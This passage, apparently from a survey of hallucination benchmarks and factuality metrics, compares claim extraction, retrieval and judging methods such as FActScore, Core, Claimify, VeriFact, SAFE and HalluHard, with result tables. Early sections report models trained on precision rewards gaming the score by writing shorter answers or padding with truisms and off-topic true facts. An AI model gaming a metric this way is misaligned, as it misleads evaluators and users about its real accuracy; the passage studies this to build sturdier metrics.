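These incentives become a bigger problem when developers train on the score. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that models rewarded only for precision learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers. Counting correct claims as well doesn't fully solve this, because a model can add facts that are true but off-topic. In one early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. The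 final reward combined precision, a term that grows slowly with the number of supported claims, and a bonus if a judge preferred the answer to one from the original model. On six benchmarks, training with this reward cut the hallucination rate by 23.1 percentage points on average and raised the number of supported claims by 23%.

The balance between these parts probably matters a lot. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewarding more claims produced longer answers, but on three benchmarks, including FActScore, those answers were less accurate than those from any other method tried.

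### Repetition and truisms

A high claim count doesn't prove that an answer is good either. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. The same trick works on the bridge summary. If it also said that the Marlow bridge is a bridge, exists, has opened, cost money, has traffic lanes and has been closed before, the source would support all six additions. The score would rise from 4/6 (67%) to 10/12 (83%), with the errors about the closure and the award still there.

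Core, their remedy, filters the list of claims before the judge sees it:

1. It checks that the claims follow from the sentences they came from, since extraction can introduce errors.
2. It gives each claim a weight based on how surprising the claim is, given a list of truisms such as "this person exists". Claims that follow directly from a truism drop out.
3. It selects the set of claims with the highest total weight, on the condition that no claim in the set entails another.

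The score is then the percentage of selected claims that are supported. In the padded bridge summary, selection should remove "is a bridge" and "exists" as truisms. It should also remove "cost money", because that follows from the more informative "cost £42 million", and the other three additions for the same reason. That leaves the original six claims and a score of 67%.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write biographies full of obvious or repeated statements.

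| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated statements | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated statements | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Another test compared normal biographies with corrupted versions, in which about half of the supported claims were made false and filler was added. With enough filler, the corrupted versions got higher FActScores than the originals, but they never scored higher with Core.

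Core relies on smaller models to decide which claims entail others, and it doesn't address brevity. It can also change the scores of ordinary text. On medical questions, with SAFE as the underlying metric, the score for normal answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues had no human labels to check whether the lower score was more accurate.

Padding can also raise scores on metrics that don't split texts into claims. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that adding empty sentences to a summary raised its score on most of the metrics they tried. The most resistant metric was a plain prompt asking GPT-4o-mini to grade the summary's consistency, which is close to G-Eval. That makes some sense, because grading the whole text doesn't require giving credit for each harmless sentence.

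Some developers now deal with repetition in the extraction prompt. For the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which use FActScore's biography prompts, the o3 model listed the claims in each answer and then checked them on the web in batches of ten. Its instructions for listing claims were to include a repeated claim only once and to skip claims irrelevant to the question, which stops simple repetition but not truisms.

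Without web search, GPT-5's reasoning model had an error rate of 3.7% on the biography prompts and o3 had 24.2%, according to *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's card. With web search, the rates were 1.0% and 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Subtracting these rates from 100 does not make them comparable to the 58.3 that ChatGPT scored in 2023, because the judge, the source and the rules for listing claims all changed.

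### Open-model versions

The original code relies on closed OpenAI models to extract claims, and its LLaMA judge has become hard to obtain. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the system so that it can use any model from the Hugging Face library. They tried four open models as judges on the claims that people had already labeled in 2023:

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
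|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 |

All four rank the three systems correctly, but their errors again depend on which system wrote the biographies. Qwen's estimate was almost exactly right for InstructGPT but 19 points too low for PerplexityAI.

For the full system, Lage and Ostermann used Olmo to extract claims and Gemma to judge them. On biographies by ten models from the 2023 comparison, this version's scores correlated above 0.99 with those of both original variants, but the levels were very different. GPT-4 scored 73.1 with ChatGPT as judge, 59.9 with LLaMA and the second check, and 50.1 with the open models. ChatGPT's own biographies scored 71.6, 60.4 and 46.5.

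The lists of claims that Olmo extracted are probably a bigger reason for the lower scores than Gemma's judgments. When Gemma judged claims that people had corrected, its score for ChatGPT was within two points of the human score. Lage and Ostermann had tested Olmo's lists only for similarity of meaning to the human lists, by matching each extracted claim with the closest human one. That test could miss a list that splits sentences differently or leaves claims out, and either could change the score even if the biography stayed the same.

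## Claimify: deciding what counts as a claim

Every claim-based score depends on the list of claims, which can be wrong in several ways. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. A list containing only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" omits most of the sentence, while a list that includes "Charles Babbage was a dancer" adds a claim that isn't in it. In either case, the score depends partly on the extractor (the model and prompt that produce the list) and not just on the text being tested.

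*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a claim extractor called Claimify and a set of tests for comparing it with other extractors. Claimify picks out checkable content and drops any sentence whose meaning the model can't determine.

### Verifiable claims

FActScore checks every statement, which suits biographies, but most other writing mixes facts with advice and opinion. If the bridge summary also said "Everyone should cross it once", FActScore would probably count that as a seventh claim and mark it unsupported, lowering the score from 67% to 57%.

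*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) deals with this by extracting only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) quotes its definition: a verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with all the modifiers (such as time and place) needed to identify it. Human raters found VeriScore's claims more sensible than those of competing methods across eight kinds of writing. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

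How much this restriction matters depends on the text. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, chose answers dense in facts, and their annotators considered 661 of 678 claims worth checking. In the chatbot answers used to test Claimify, 37% of sentences contained no factual claim.

### Claimify's three stages

Claimify takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences, and runs each sentence through three stages. At each stage, the model also receives some of the surrounding sentences.

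1. *Selection.* The model decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable and cuts whatever isn't. One test sentence said that an explosion can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. The model kept the number and cut "mind blowing". It dropped a sentence saying that a treatment "could revolutionize transplantation", because that is speculation.
2. *Disambiguation.* The model looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context says that Company A builds solar panels and Company B saves water on farms, the second reading is clear. The standard is whether a group of readers would probably agree.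 If they wouldn't, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.
3. *Decomposition.* The model splits what is left into claims that make sense alone. Square brackets mark anything it inferred from the context, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Dropping ambiguous sentences avoids checking claims the writer didn't mean, but it can also hide errors. The last sentence of the bridge summary is "It closed for nine weeks in 2021 and won a design award." A strict model might classify it as ambiguous because readers would disagree about whether the award also came in 2021. If the model dropped the sentence, both errors would disappear from the list of claims, and the summary would score four out of four.

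### Entailment, coverage and decontextualization

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on BingCheck, a set of 396 long answers that Microsoft Copilot wrote from web search results. Three annotators marked which of its 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. All the extractors used GPT-4o, which also graded their output on three properties.

*Entailment* means that if the text is true, the claim must be true. GPT-4o's verdicts differed from the researchers' on 5 of 80 claims.

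*Coverage* means that the claims capture everything checkable and leave out the rest. To measure this, GPT-4o broke each sentence into small pieces of information, labeled each piece as checkable or not, and judged whether the claims included it. For "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the claims should include both numbers and omit "iconic".

Earlier researchers tested *decontextualization* by asking people whether each claim made sense alone, but Metropolitansky and Larson argue that such judgments can mislead. "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense alone, but in their example Smith was talking about electric vehicles. A search might find Smith opposing regulation of AI, and the judge would then call the claim false. They therefore test whether the missing context changes the verdict. GPT-4o writes a second version of the claim with as much context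 as possible, the system searches for evidence on each version, and the two verdicts should match.

A claim can fail the test even when the verdicts match, if the evidence supports it for the wrong reason. For example, the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, but a page about a building architect named Miller would also support it.

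The table compares Claimify with three other extractors. SAFE splits the text into claims and then rewrites each claim in a separate step. DnD, from *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. The last column uses evidence from Google.

| Extractor | Claims | Entailed | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out | Passed context test |
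|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

VeriScore rarely includes opinions but misses almost half of the checkable details. SAFE and DnD capture most of those details but also include a lot that nobody can check. Claimify does well at both capturing checkable details and leaving out the rest. Its lead in preserving context is much smaller. Adding the missing context changed the verdict for 11.5% of its claims, compared with 12% to 13% for the others.

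These results come from one dataset and one model. One of the researchers was also an annotator and settled many of the disagreements, so the labels probably reflect the Claimify team's idea of what is checkable. That may explain part of VeriScore's low coverage. The tests also don't show whether scores computed from Claimify's lists agree better with human scores. Other developers have found the three criteria useful. *JointCQ* (2025), for example, filters extracted claims by having a language model answer yes or no on each criterion.

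### Granularity

Metropolitansky and Larson left out a fourth property, atomicity, which means that a claim can't be split further, because they argue that splitting has no clear end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but it also contains "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Wang and colleagues also call "atomic" subjective. They point out that "Canada is a constitutional monarchy, and as such, it does not have a king" could be one claim or two.

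This choice can move the score of an unchanged text. Here is the bridge summary under the support rule, with four ways of splitting it:

| Change to the original six claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Split the closure into "closed in 2021" and "the closure lasted nine weeks" | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Merge the traffic lanes and the cycle path into one claim | 3 of 5 | 60% |
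| Split the award into "won an award" and "the award was for design" | 4 of 7 | 57% |

Splitting a partly correct claim raises the score because the correct part then earns credit. Splitting an entirely unsupported claim lowers it because one invented detail then counts as two failures. The contradiction rule has the same weakness, since splitting the claim about the closure raises the summary's score from 5/6 (83%) to 6/7 (86%). Under the strict rule, the summary fails no matter how the extractor splits it.

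Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, try to give partial credit consistently. Their system stores each claim as a core statement with separate qualifiers for details such as time. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments" becomes a core statement about the population, with the date and the exclusion as qualifiers. The judge sees all the parts together, so it has the context, but it marks which ones are wrong, and each counts separately in the score. On the bridge summary, "nine weeks" would probably become a qualifier of "closed in 2021", giving 5/7 again.

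Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with VeriScore and RefChecker on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had scored for FActScore. With their main judge model, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, RefChecker's by 8.5 and VeriScore's by 9.0. All three correlated with the human scores at 0.88 or 0.89. The three systems split text very differently, so their similar results are decent evidence that how finely a text is split has only a modest effect on how whole biographies score relative to each other. It probably matters more for short texts like the bridge summary, where a single claim can be a sixth of the score.

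Another option is to write down the rule for what counts as one claim. *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical claims, has one rule for consumer health answers and another for clinical cases. In a consumer answer, a sentence listing drowsiness, dizziness and confusion as side effects yields three claims. In a clinical case, each sentence is normally one claim, even if it describes a chain of causes. Scores from the two parts aren't directly comparable, but readers can see why from the written rules.

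### How much extractors differ

Extraction methods can produce very different numbers of claims from the same text. Wanner and colleagues ran several methods on the same biographies, written by 12 language models. According to *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024), the results ranged from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography. The lowest count came from a prompt to segment a sentence into individual facts, and the highest came from a prompt to split the sentence as much as possible. The prompts also included different worked examples.

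That range excludes the finest method, which Wanner and colleagues designed. It draws on Bertrand Russell's theory of logical atomism, and each claim gives either one property of a thing or one relation between two things. It produced an average of 42.3 claims that followed from the original sentences, compared with 20.0 for the coarsest method. Wanner and colleagues treat a higher number as a sign that an extractor is better, because it splits the text more finely without adding unsupported claims.

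But many of the extra claims add little information. When the later DnDScore paper applied this method to a sentence about Liam Neeson's role in *Schindler's List*, one of the claims was that *Schindler's List* is a film. Core, the filter for repetition and truisms, cut the average list in that paper from 43.5 claims to 24.0. The average score fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%, so for ordinary biographies the redundant claims mostly added checking work.

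The differences are at least as large on other kinds of text. *Peerify* (2026) compared extractors on scientific peer reviews. The one from FENICE found 739 claims, the small model Qwen3-4b found 923, and Gemma found 2,464. A judge compared each extractor's claims with a reference list and found 87% to 89% of them correct. Gemma's claims covered 76% of the reference list and FENICE's covered 54%, so an extractor that finds fewer claims may be missing some as well as splitting them less finely.

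Changing the model can matter as much as changing the method. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) had six models extract claims from the same set of articles. The mean number of claims per article ranged from 13.95 for Gemma-27b to 22.44 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's lists varied from 9 claims to 72. Each model then judged what share of the claims it had extracted were preserved in a summary, which measures completeness rather than hallucination.

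Alotaibi and colleagues warn that a model that extracts fewer, broader claims may give higher completeness scores. Gemma-27b's average was indeed twice GPT-4o's (0.290 compared with 0.144). But the other four models' averages ranged from 0.233 to 0.798, even though each extracted about 16 claims per article. They must have picked different claims or judged them by different standards, so two judges' scores would not be comparable just because both extracted the same number of claims. The judges agreed more about the bottom of the ranking, where all six put the same model's summaries last.

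### Too little context or too much

An extractor also has to decide how much context to add to each claim. Gunjal and Durrett use the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. If a biography of her includes a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships, the claim "Ann Jansson won a medal" could match a page about someone else with the same name. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Adding her date of birth and club as well could lead the judge to reject a true claim, because a page about the right person might not mention them.

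Gunjal and Durrett call a claim "molecular" if it has enough context to be unambiguous and no more. When several details would identify a person, the extractor should choose the one that the most documents are likely to confirm, so "rugby player" is better than the name of a former club. In their method, GPT-4 Turbo first names the claim's subject and judges from its training whether others share that name. If so, it picks a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession, and uses the original text to rewrite the claim with that detail.

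They ran separate experiments on the harm from too little context and from too much. To measure the harm from too much, they rewrote claims from Factcheck-Bench to add context, then generated articles that supported the original claim but omitted an added detail. For example, an article might confirm that an album came out in 2018 without saying that it was a compilation. After checking the flagged cases by hand, they found that unnecessary context had turned a supported claim into an unsupported one in 1.7% of all cases with SAFE's rewriting prompt and 9.6% with a simpler prompt. A biography can contain dozens of claims, so even these rates can produce errors in a single text.

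The other experiment used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and, for supported claims, was based on the right person's page.

| Claims | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on unsupported claims | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Simple rewriting | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| SAFE's rewriting | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
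| Molecular | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

Adding any context helped. Molecular claims were the best at exposing unsupported statements, but the judge still missed more than 60% of those statements, and simple rewriting had higher overall accuracy. The case for molecular claims therefore depends partly on their having less unnecessary detail. Gunjal and Durrett inspected 25 claims from each method and rated 52% of the molecular claims as having the right amount of context, compared with 24% for SAFE and 16% for simple rewriting. The sample was small, and the molecular method was their own.

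DnDScore instead keeps the bare claim separate from its context. The judge receives the source, the bare claim and a version of the claim with context, with instructions to verify only the bare claim. Suppose an extractor rewrote one of the bridge claims as "The Marlow bridge, which closed for nine weeks in 2021, carries a cycle path." An ordinary judge should reject this because of the nine weeks, so one error would fail two claims. A DnDScore judge should use the added words only to identify the bridge, and pass the claim about the cycle path.

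Wanner and colleagues tried both approaches on the same biographies, which were released with FActScore. Ordinary FActScore scores averaged 33.0% with bare claims and 46.0% when the same claims had context. DnDScore averages ranged from 41.5% to 61.5%, depending on how the extractor split the text and added context.

Most of the changed verdicts went from unsupported to supported. In one comparison, adding context to the claims changed 16% of all verdicts in that direction, and in nearly half of those cases the rewriting had replaced a pronoun. So the judge had been rejecting many claims because it was unclear who "he" or "she" was. That judge was a small LLaMA model from 2023, and current models may make this mistake less often.

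Adding context occasionally led the judge to reject a claim it had accepted. It accepted that "the sitcom" had Matthew Perry as a lead actor until the rewritten claim named a show in which he was not the lead. Added context can also be wrong. One rewritten claim gave the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera another wrestler's real name, and the judge then rejected the true claim that he had begun his wrestling career, which it accepted with DnDScore. These examples suggest that separating the claim from its context helps, but the experiment had no human labels for the biographies, so it can't show whether 33%, 46% or 61.5% is closest to the truth.

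### Checking the claims by hand

The extractor might also replace an error in the text with the right answer, and the judge would then pass a statement that the writer never made. If "nine weeks" became "nine days", the bridge summary would score 5/6. To prevent this, the extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes an instruction to copy each claim exactly, even if it looks wrong. The same prompt allows at most ten claims per answer, which would leave much of a long biography unchecked.

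A recent manual check suggests that a good extractor rarely invents or alters anything. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 responses and found that 409 were true to the text. Thirteen of the 410 were accurate but needed the surrounding text to make sense, and only three claims were missing from the lists.

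This result is reassuring, but only for one extractor and one kind of text. The responses were biographies and factual answers about science and geography, which contain few of the opinions and ambiguous sentences that Claimify must handle. DnD's 89.1% entailment rate on Copilot's answers shows other extractors can do worse. The 13 claims that could not stand alone amount to nearly one per response, and Bouchard and colleagues did not test how often the missing context would have changed a verdict.

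The check also did not cover granularity. The six-claim and seven-claim lists for the bridge summary are both complete and true to the text, so both would pass, even though the first gives a score of 67% and the second 71%.

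## VeriFact and HalluHard: finding the evidence

A judge can read the whole source of the bridge summary, but a patient's medical records are often too long to read in full, and the web always is. In those cases the system has to search for evidence, and the judge sees only what the search returns, so the judge's verdict can be wrong even if it reads that evidence correctly.

VeriFact searches only one patient's records, while HalluHard's judge searches the open web and tries to read the sources that a model cites.

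### VeriFact's search through patient records

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a system that checks summaries of a hospital stay against the patient's clinical notes. It has four steps:

1. *Split the summary.* Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, rewrites the summary as short claims. In a second version of the system, each sentence counts as one claim.
2. *Split the records.* The system cuts every note into chunks of up to about 100 words and breaks these into short statements in the same way. It stores each statement with the date and type of the note it came from.
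3. *Search.* For each claim, the system looks for the most relevant statements in the records. The best versions combined a search by meaning with a search by shared words, had another model re-rank the results, and kept the top 50.
4. *Give a verdict.* Llama reads the claim alongside those statements, chooses a verdict and explains it.

The verdicts are "Supported", "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed". "Not Supported" covers claims that the records contradict and claims that they only partly support. Chung and colleagues kept it separate from "Not Addressed" because clinicians would correct a claim that conflicts with the records, but a claim that the records don't mention might be new information that they want to add.

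In the paper's example, VeriFact found support for 27 of a summary's 30 claims. It marked one claim "Not Supported" because the summary said doctors intubated the patient for worsening septic shock, while the notes said it was for a procedure. It gave the same label to a claim about a history of cardiomyopathy. The judge's explanation was that the retrieved statements didn't mention cardiomyopathy. By the system's own definitions, that should make the claim "Not Addressed".

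### How well VeriFact agrees with clinicians

To test the system, Chung and colleagues used the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries, one by the original clinician and one that Llama wrote from the notes. The team split the summaries into claims and also into sentences, which gave 13,290 items. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labeled each item, which took 1,618 hours, or almost two and a half minutes per label. The majority label became the reference, and other physicians settled the 478 cases in which all three disagreed.

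The paper's abstract compares VeriFact's best agreement with the reference labels, 92.7% for sentences, with the highest agreement between clinicians, 88.5% for claims. It suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician. Because the abstract's figures use different units, the table compares VeriFact and clinicians on the same unit for Llama's summaries.

| Unit | Two clinicians agree | VeriFact agrees with the reference | Another clinician agrees with the reference (rough estimate) |
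|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | 93% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | 90% |

The last column is needed because a majority vote is easier to agree with than a single clinician, since it cancels some individual mistakes. The estimate assumes only two labels and clinicians who err independently. On those assumptions, VeriFact does somewhat worse than a clinician on claims and somewhat better on sentences. Its figures are slightly inflated because Chung and colleagues chose the best settings using the same labels.

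The higher score for sentences may come from the evidence rather than the judge. The system split the records the same way as the summary, and a sentence held about 2.2 times as much information as a claim. Fifty retrieved sentences therefore gave the judge much more information than 50 retrieved claims.

Clinicians agreed much less about which claims were unsupported. Where at least one of the three chose "Not Supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. That is about the one in three we would expect if a single clinician disagreed with the other two each time. Overall agreement was high mainly because most claims in Llama's summaries were supported.

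VeriFact did worse on summaries written by clinicians. The clinicians who wrote them could draw on notes from other wards and bedside conversations, which MIMIC-III lacks, so many true statements had no support in the records. Agreement with the reference was 79.2% for claims and 78.5% for sentences, even when Chung and colleagues merged the two negative verdicts. It was 10 to 15 points lower with three verdicts, because the judge often chose "Not Supported" where clinicians chose "Not Addressed". A hospital could see a similar drop if its clinicians add their own knowledge to a machine-written draft.

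### Two checks on a medical judge

In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied plain-language summaries of medical research that language models had tailored to individual readers. GPT-5.2 judged the summaries in two ways, and medical annotators reviewed samples of each kind of judgment.

In the first review, the judge and human annotators decided whether evidence supported a single claim. The evidence was the abstract for claims that restated the research, and five snippets from PubMed, a database of medical papers, for claims that added background. The judge agreed with the majority of three annotators on 70 of 77 claims (90.9%). Pairs of annotators agreed 86% to 90% of the time.

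In the second review, four annotators and the judge each assessed whether a whole summary introduced, amplified or validated biased framing about protected groups. The judge agreed with the majority of annotators on 60% of summaries, and agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 40% to 100%.

The first review suggests that GPT-5.2 is about as reliable as a medical annotator at checking claims for hallucination, though with only 77 claims, the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%. The second review didn't assess hallucination, so the fall from 90.9% to 60% can't show that judges handle claims better than whole summaries.

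### SAFE and searching the web

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, established the approach that later methods follow for checking long answers against the web. Wei, Yang and colleagues released it in 2024 with LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. For each claim, a language model writes a Google query, reads the result snippets and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. FActScore checks claims only against the Wikipedia page of the person the text is about.

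*MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of claims and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. This is good evidence that SAFE was more accurate than those crowd workers, but its own accuracy is harder to infer. It would be about 93% if SAFE and the workers were right whenever they agreed, and lower if they were sometimes both wrong.

More searching doesn't necessarily help. In the test where SAFE agreed with people on 84% of claims from biographies, Zhao and colleagues' own checker reached 89.3% with one search per claim instead of five. SAFE cost $0.49 and took almost 29 minutes per response, while their checker was more than seven times cheaper and four times faster.

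Changing the collection may matter less than expected, at least for well-known topics. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia searches to save money. The number of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's count, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. These are correlations between totals, so the two versions could still have disagreed about individual claims.

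### F1@K: adding recall to precision

To stop a model from raising its score by saying little, SAFE's developers added a term for recall, which they defined as the number of supported claims compared with a target number, K. Song and colleagues use the same score in VeriScore:

> P = supported claims ÷ all claims
>
> R = supported claims ÷ K, or 1 if that is smaller
>
> F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

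The score is zero if no claims are supported. Here are the scores for the bridge summary, the one-line summary that gives only the cost, and the version padded with six truisms such as "the Marlow bridge exists".

| Text | Supported claims | Precision | F1@6 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 1 of 1 | 100% | 29% | 3% |
| Bridge summary | 4 of 6 | 67% | 67% | 11% |
| Padded summary | 10 of 12 | 83% | 91% | 26% |

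F1@K removes the one-line summary's advantage but increases the gain from padding. Adding the truisms raises precision by 17 points and F1@6 by 24, because truisms also count toward recall.

The choice of K also has a large effect on scores. On LongFact, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K set to 64 and 66.4 with K set to 178, according to Bang and colleagues. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8, but its F1@64 was only 73.5, which implies roughly 39 supported claims per answer. LongFact bases K on the length that people prefer. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the responses being compared, so adding a wordy model can lower the others' scores.

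In effect, this kind of recall measures length, since any supported claim counts. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) instead extracts the facts in a medical review's published conclusions and measures recall as the share of them that a generated conclusion covers. Truisms wouldn't raise that score. But this method needs a trusted reference answer for every question, which open-ended questions usually lack.

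### HalluHard's planner and full-text search

By 2025, LongFact had become easy for the best models. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD* that OpenAI's GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of about 1% on it, even without web search. They built a harder benchmark of 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The model under test answers an opening question and then two follow-ups that another language model writes. The tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming.

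The judge then works through these steps:

1. *Extract claims.* A language model lists claims that have both a citation and some content attributed to it. The evaluation samples up to five per answer.
2. *Plan and search.* A planner writes a query and gets five candidate sources. It then decides whether the evidence is sufficient or it should refine the query and search again, up to five times.
3. *Read the sources.* In each round, the system can open about two web pages and one PDF. It splits their text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words.
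4. *Give a verdict.* The judge, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the content. The claim is a hallucination if either check fails. If the judge can't decide, the system passes the claim to a model that can search the web for itself.

The score is

> hallucination rate = hallucinated claims ÷ extracted and verifiable claims

If the bridge summary cited its source after every claim, its rate would be 2/6, or 33%. If it cited nothing, the extractor shouldn't list any of its claims, so the errors wouldn't affect the score.

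The second check is a strict version of the support rule. In one of the paper's examples, a model described SimpleQA, a real benchmark, as containing "time-sensitive" questions. The SimpleQA paper says that the benchmark's answers should not change over time, so the claim counts as a hallucination even though the citation is correct.

HalluHard treats missing evidence differently depending on the reason. In its legal prompt, a claim is a hallucination if the judge can't find the cited case, if the citation is too vague to identify one, or if the case supports only part of the claim. But if a website is down or blocks access, the judge marks the checks "N/A" and does not count a hallucination. The formula's denominator includes only verifiable claims, so it should exclude these cases. Statements where the model admits it needs to check a source don't count as hallucinations either.

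### Accuracy, time and cost compared with SAFE

Fan and colleagues tested three automatic judges on about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. Two postgraduate students had labeled the claims, and the judges' verdicts were compared with the labels the students agreed on.

| Comparison | Source exists as cited | Source supports the content |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
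| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge beat SAFE by six points on content, a difference of only about seven claims. In half of the cases where it was right and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little text to judge the claim. For example, a model cited a review of leptoquarks, a hypothetical kind of particle, for a claim about how they affect a rare particle decay. SAFE received only snippets describing the review in general and rejected the claim. HalluHard's judge opened the review and found its discussion of the decay. In the other half, the judges differed in how strictly they matched wording, which was also the main reason the two students disagreed.

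One person reviewed 100 of the judge model's verdicts on legal cases and agreed with 94% of those on whether the source exists and 86% of those on content. This is weaker evidence because seeing a verdict first can make a reviewer more likely to accept it.

The judge took about as long as the OpenAI model with web search and cost about a third as much. The searches for ten answers cost $0.11, and the rest was for GPT-5-mini. Zhao and colleagues' figures for SAFE, $0.49 and 29 minutes per response, come from biographies and a different setup, so they don't show whether SAFE or the judge is cheaper on the same text.

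### HalluHard's results

The table gives hallucination rates from early 2026 for some of the models Fan and colleagues tested. Newer models have since replaced most of them.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
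| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |

These rates aren't directly comparable to the 1% on LongFact, because the two benchmarks measure different things. HalluHard's questions cover more obscure material, and a true claim fails if the cited source doesn't contain every detail, so an 84% rate on research questions doesn't mean that 84% of the claims were false.

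Web search removed most invented citations. On research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. But even with search, the cited source failed to support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because the models couldn't open PDFs from their search results. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources while GPT cited more research papers, which may explain some of the gap.

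The average column mixes two units, because the coding figures are shares of whole responses rather than claims. Under the strict rule used for code, a response fails if it contains even one invented package, installation command or function. Fan and colleagues judged whole responses because a response can define its own functions. A web search would not find such a function, and a judge given only the function call would wrongly flag it.

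Outside coding, the rates tended to rise over a conversation. On research questions, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later answers, depending on the model.

### True claims without evidence, false claims with it

The leptoquark case is the first kind of retrieval error, in which a judge rejects a true claim because the search missed the right passage. HalluHard's judge makes this error too. It found a 2003 US appeals court decision online but rejected a correct citation to it because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers. Under HalluHard's rules, the citation counted as a hallucination by the model.

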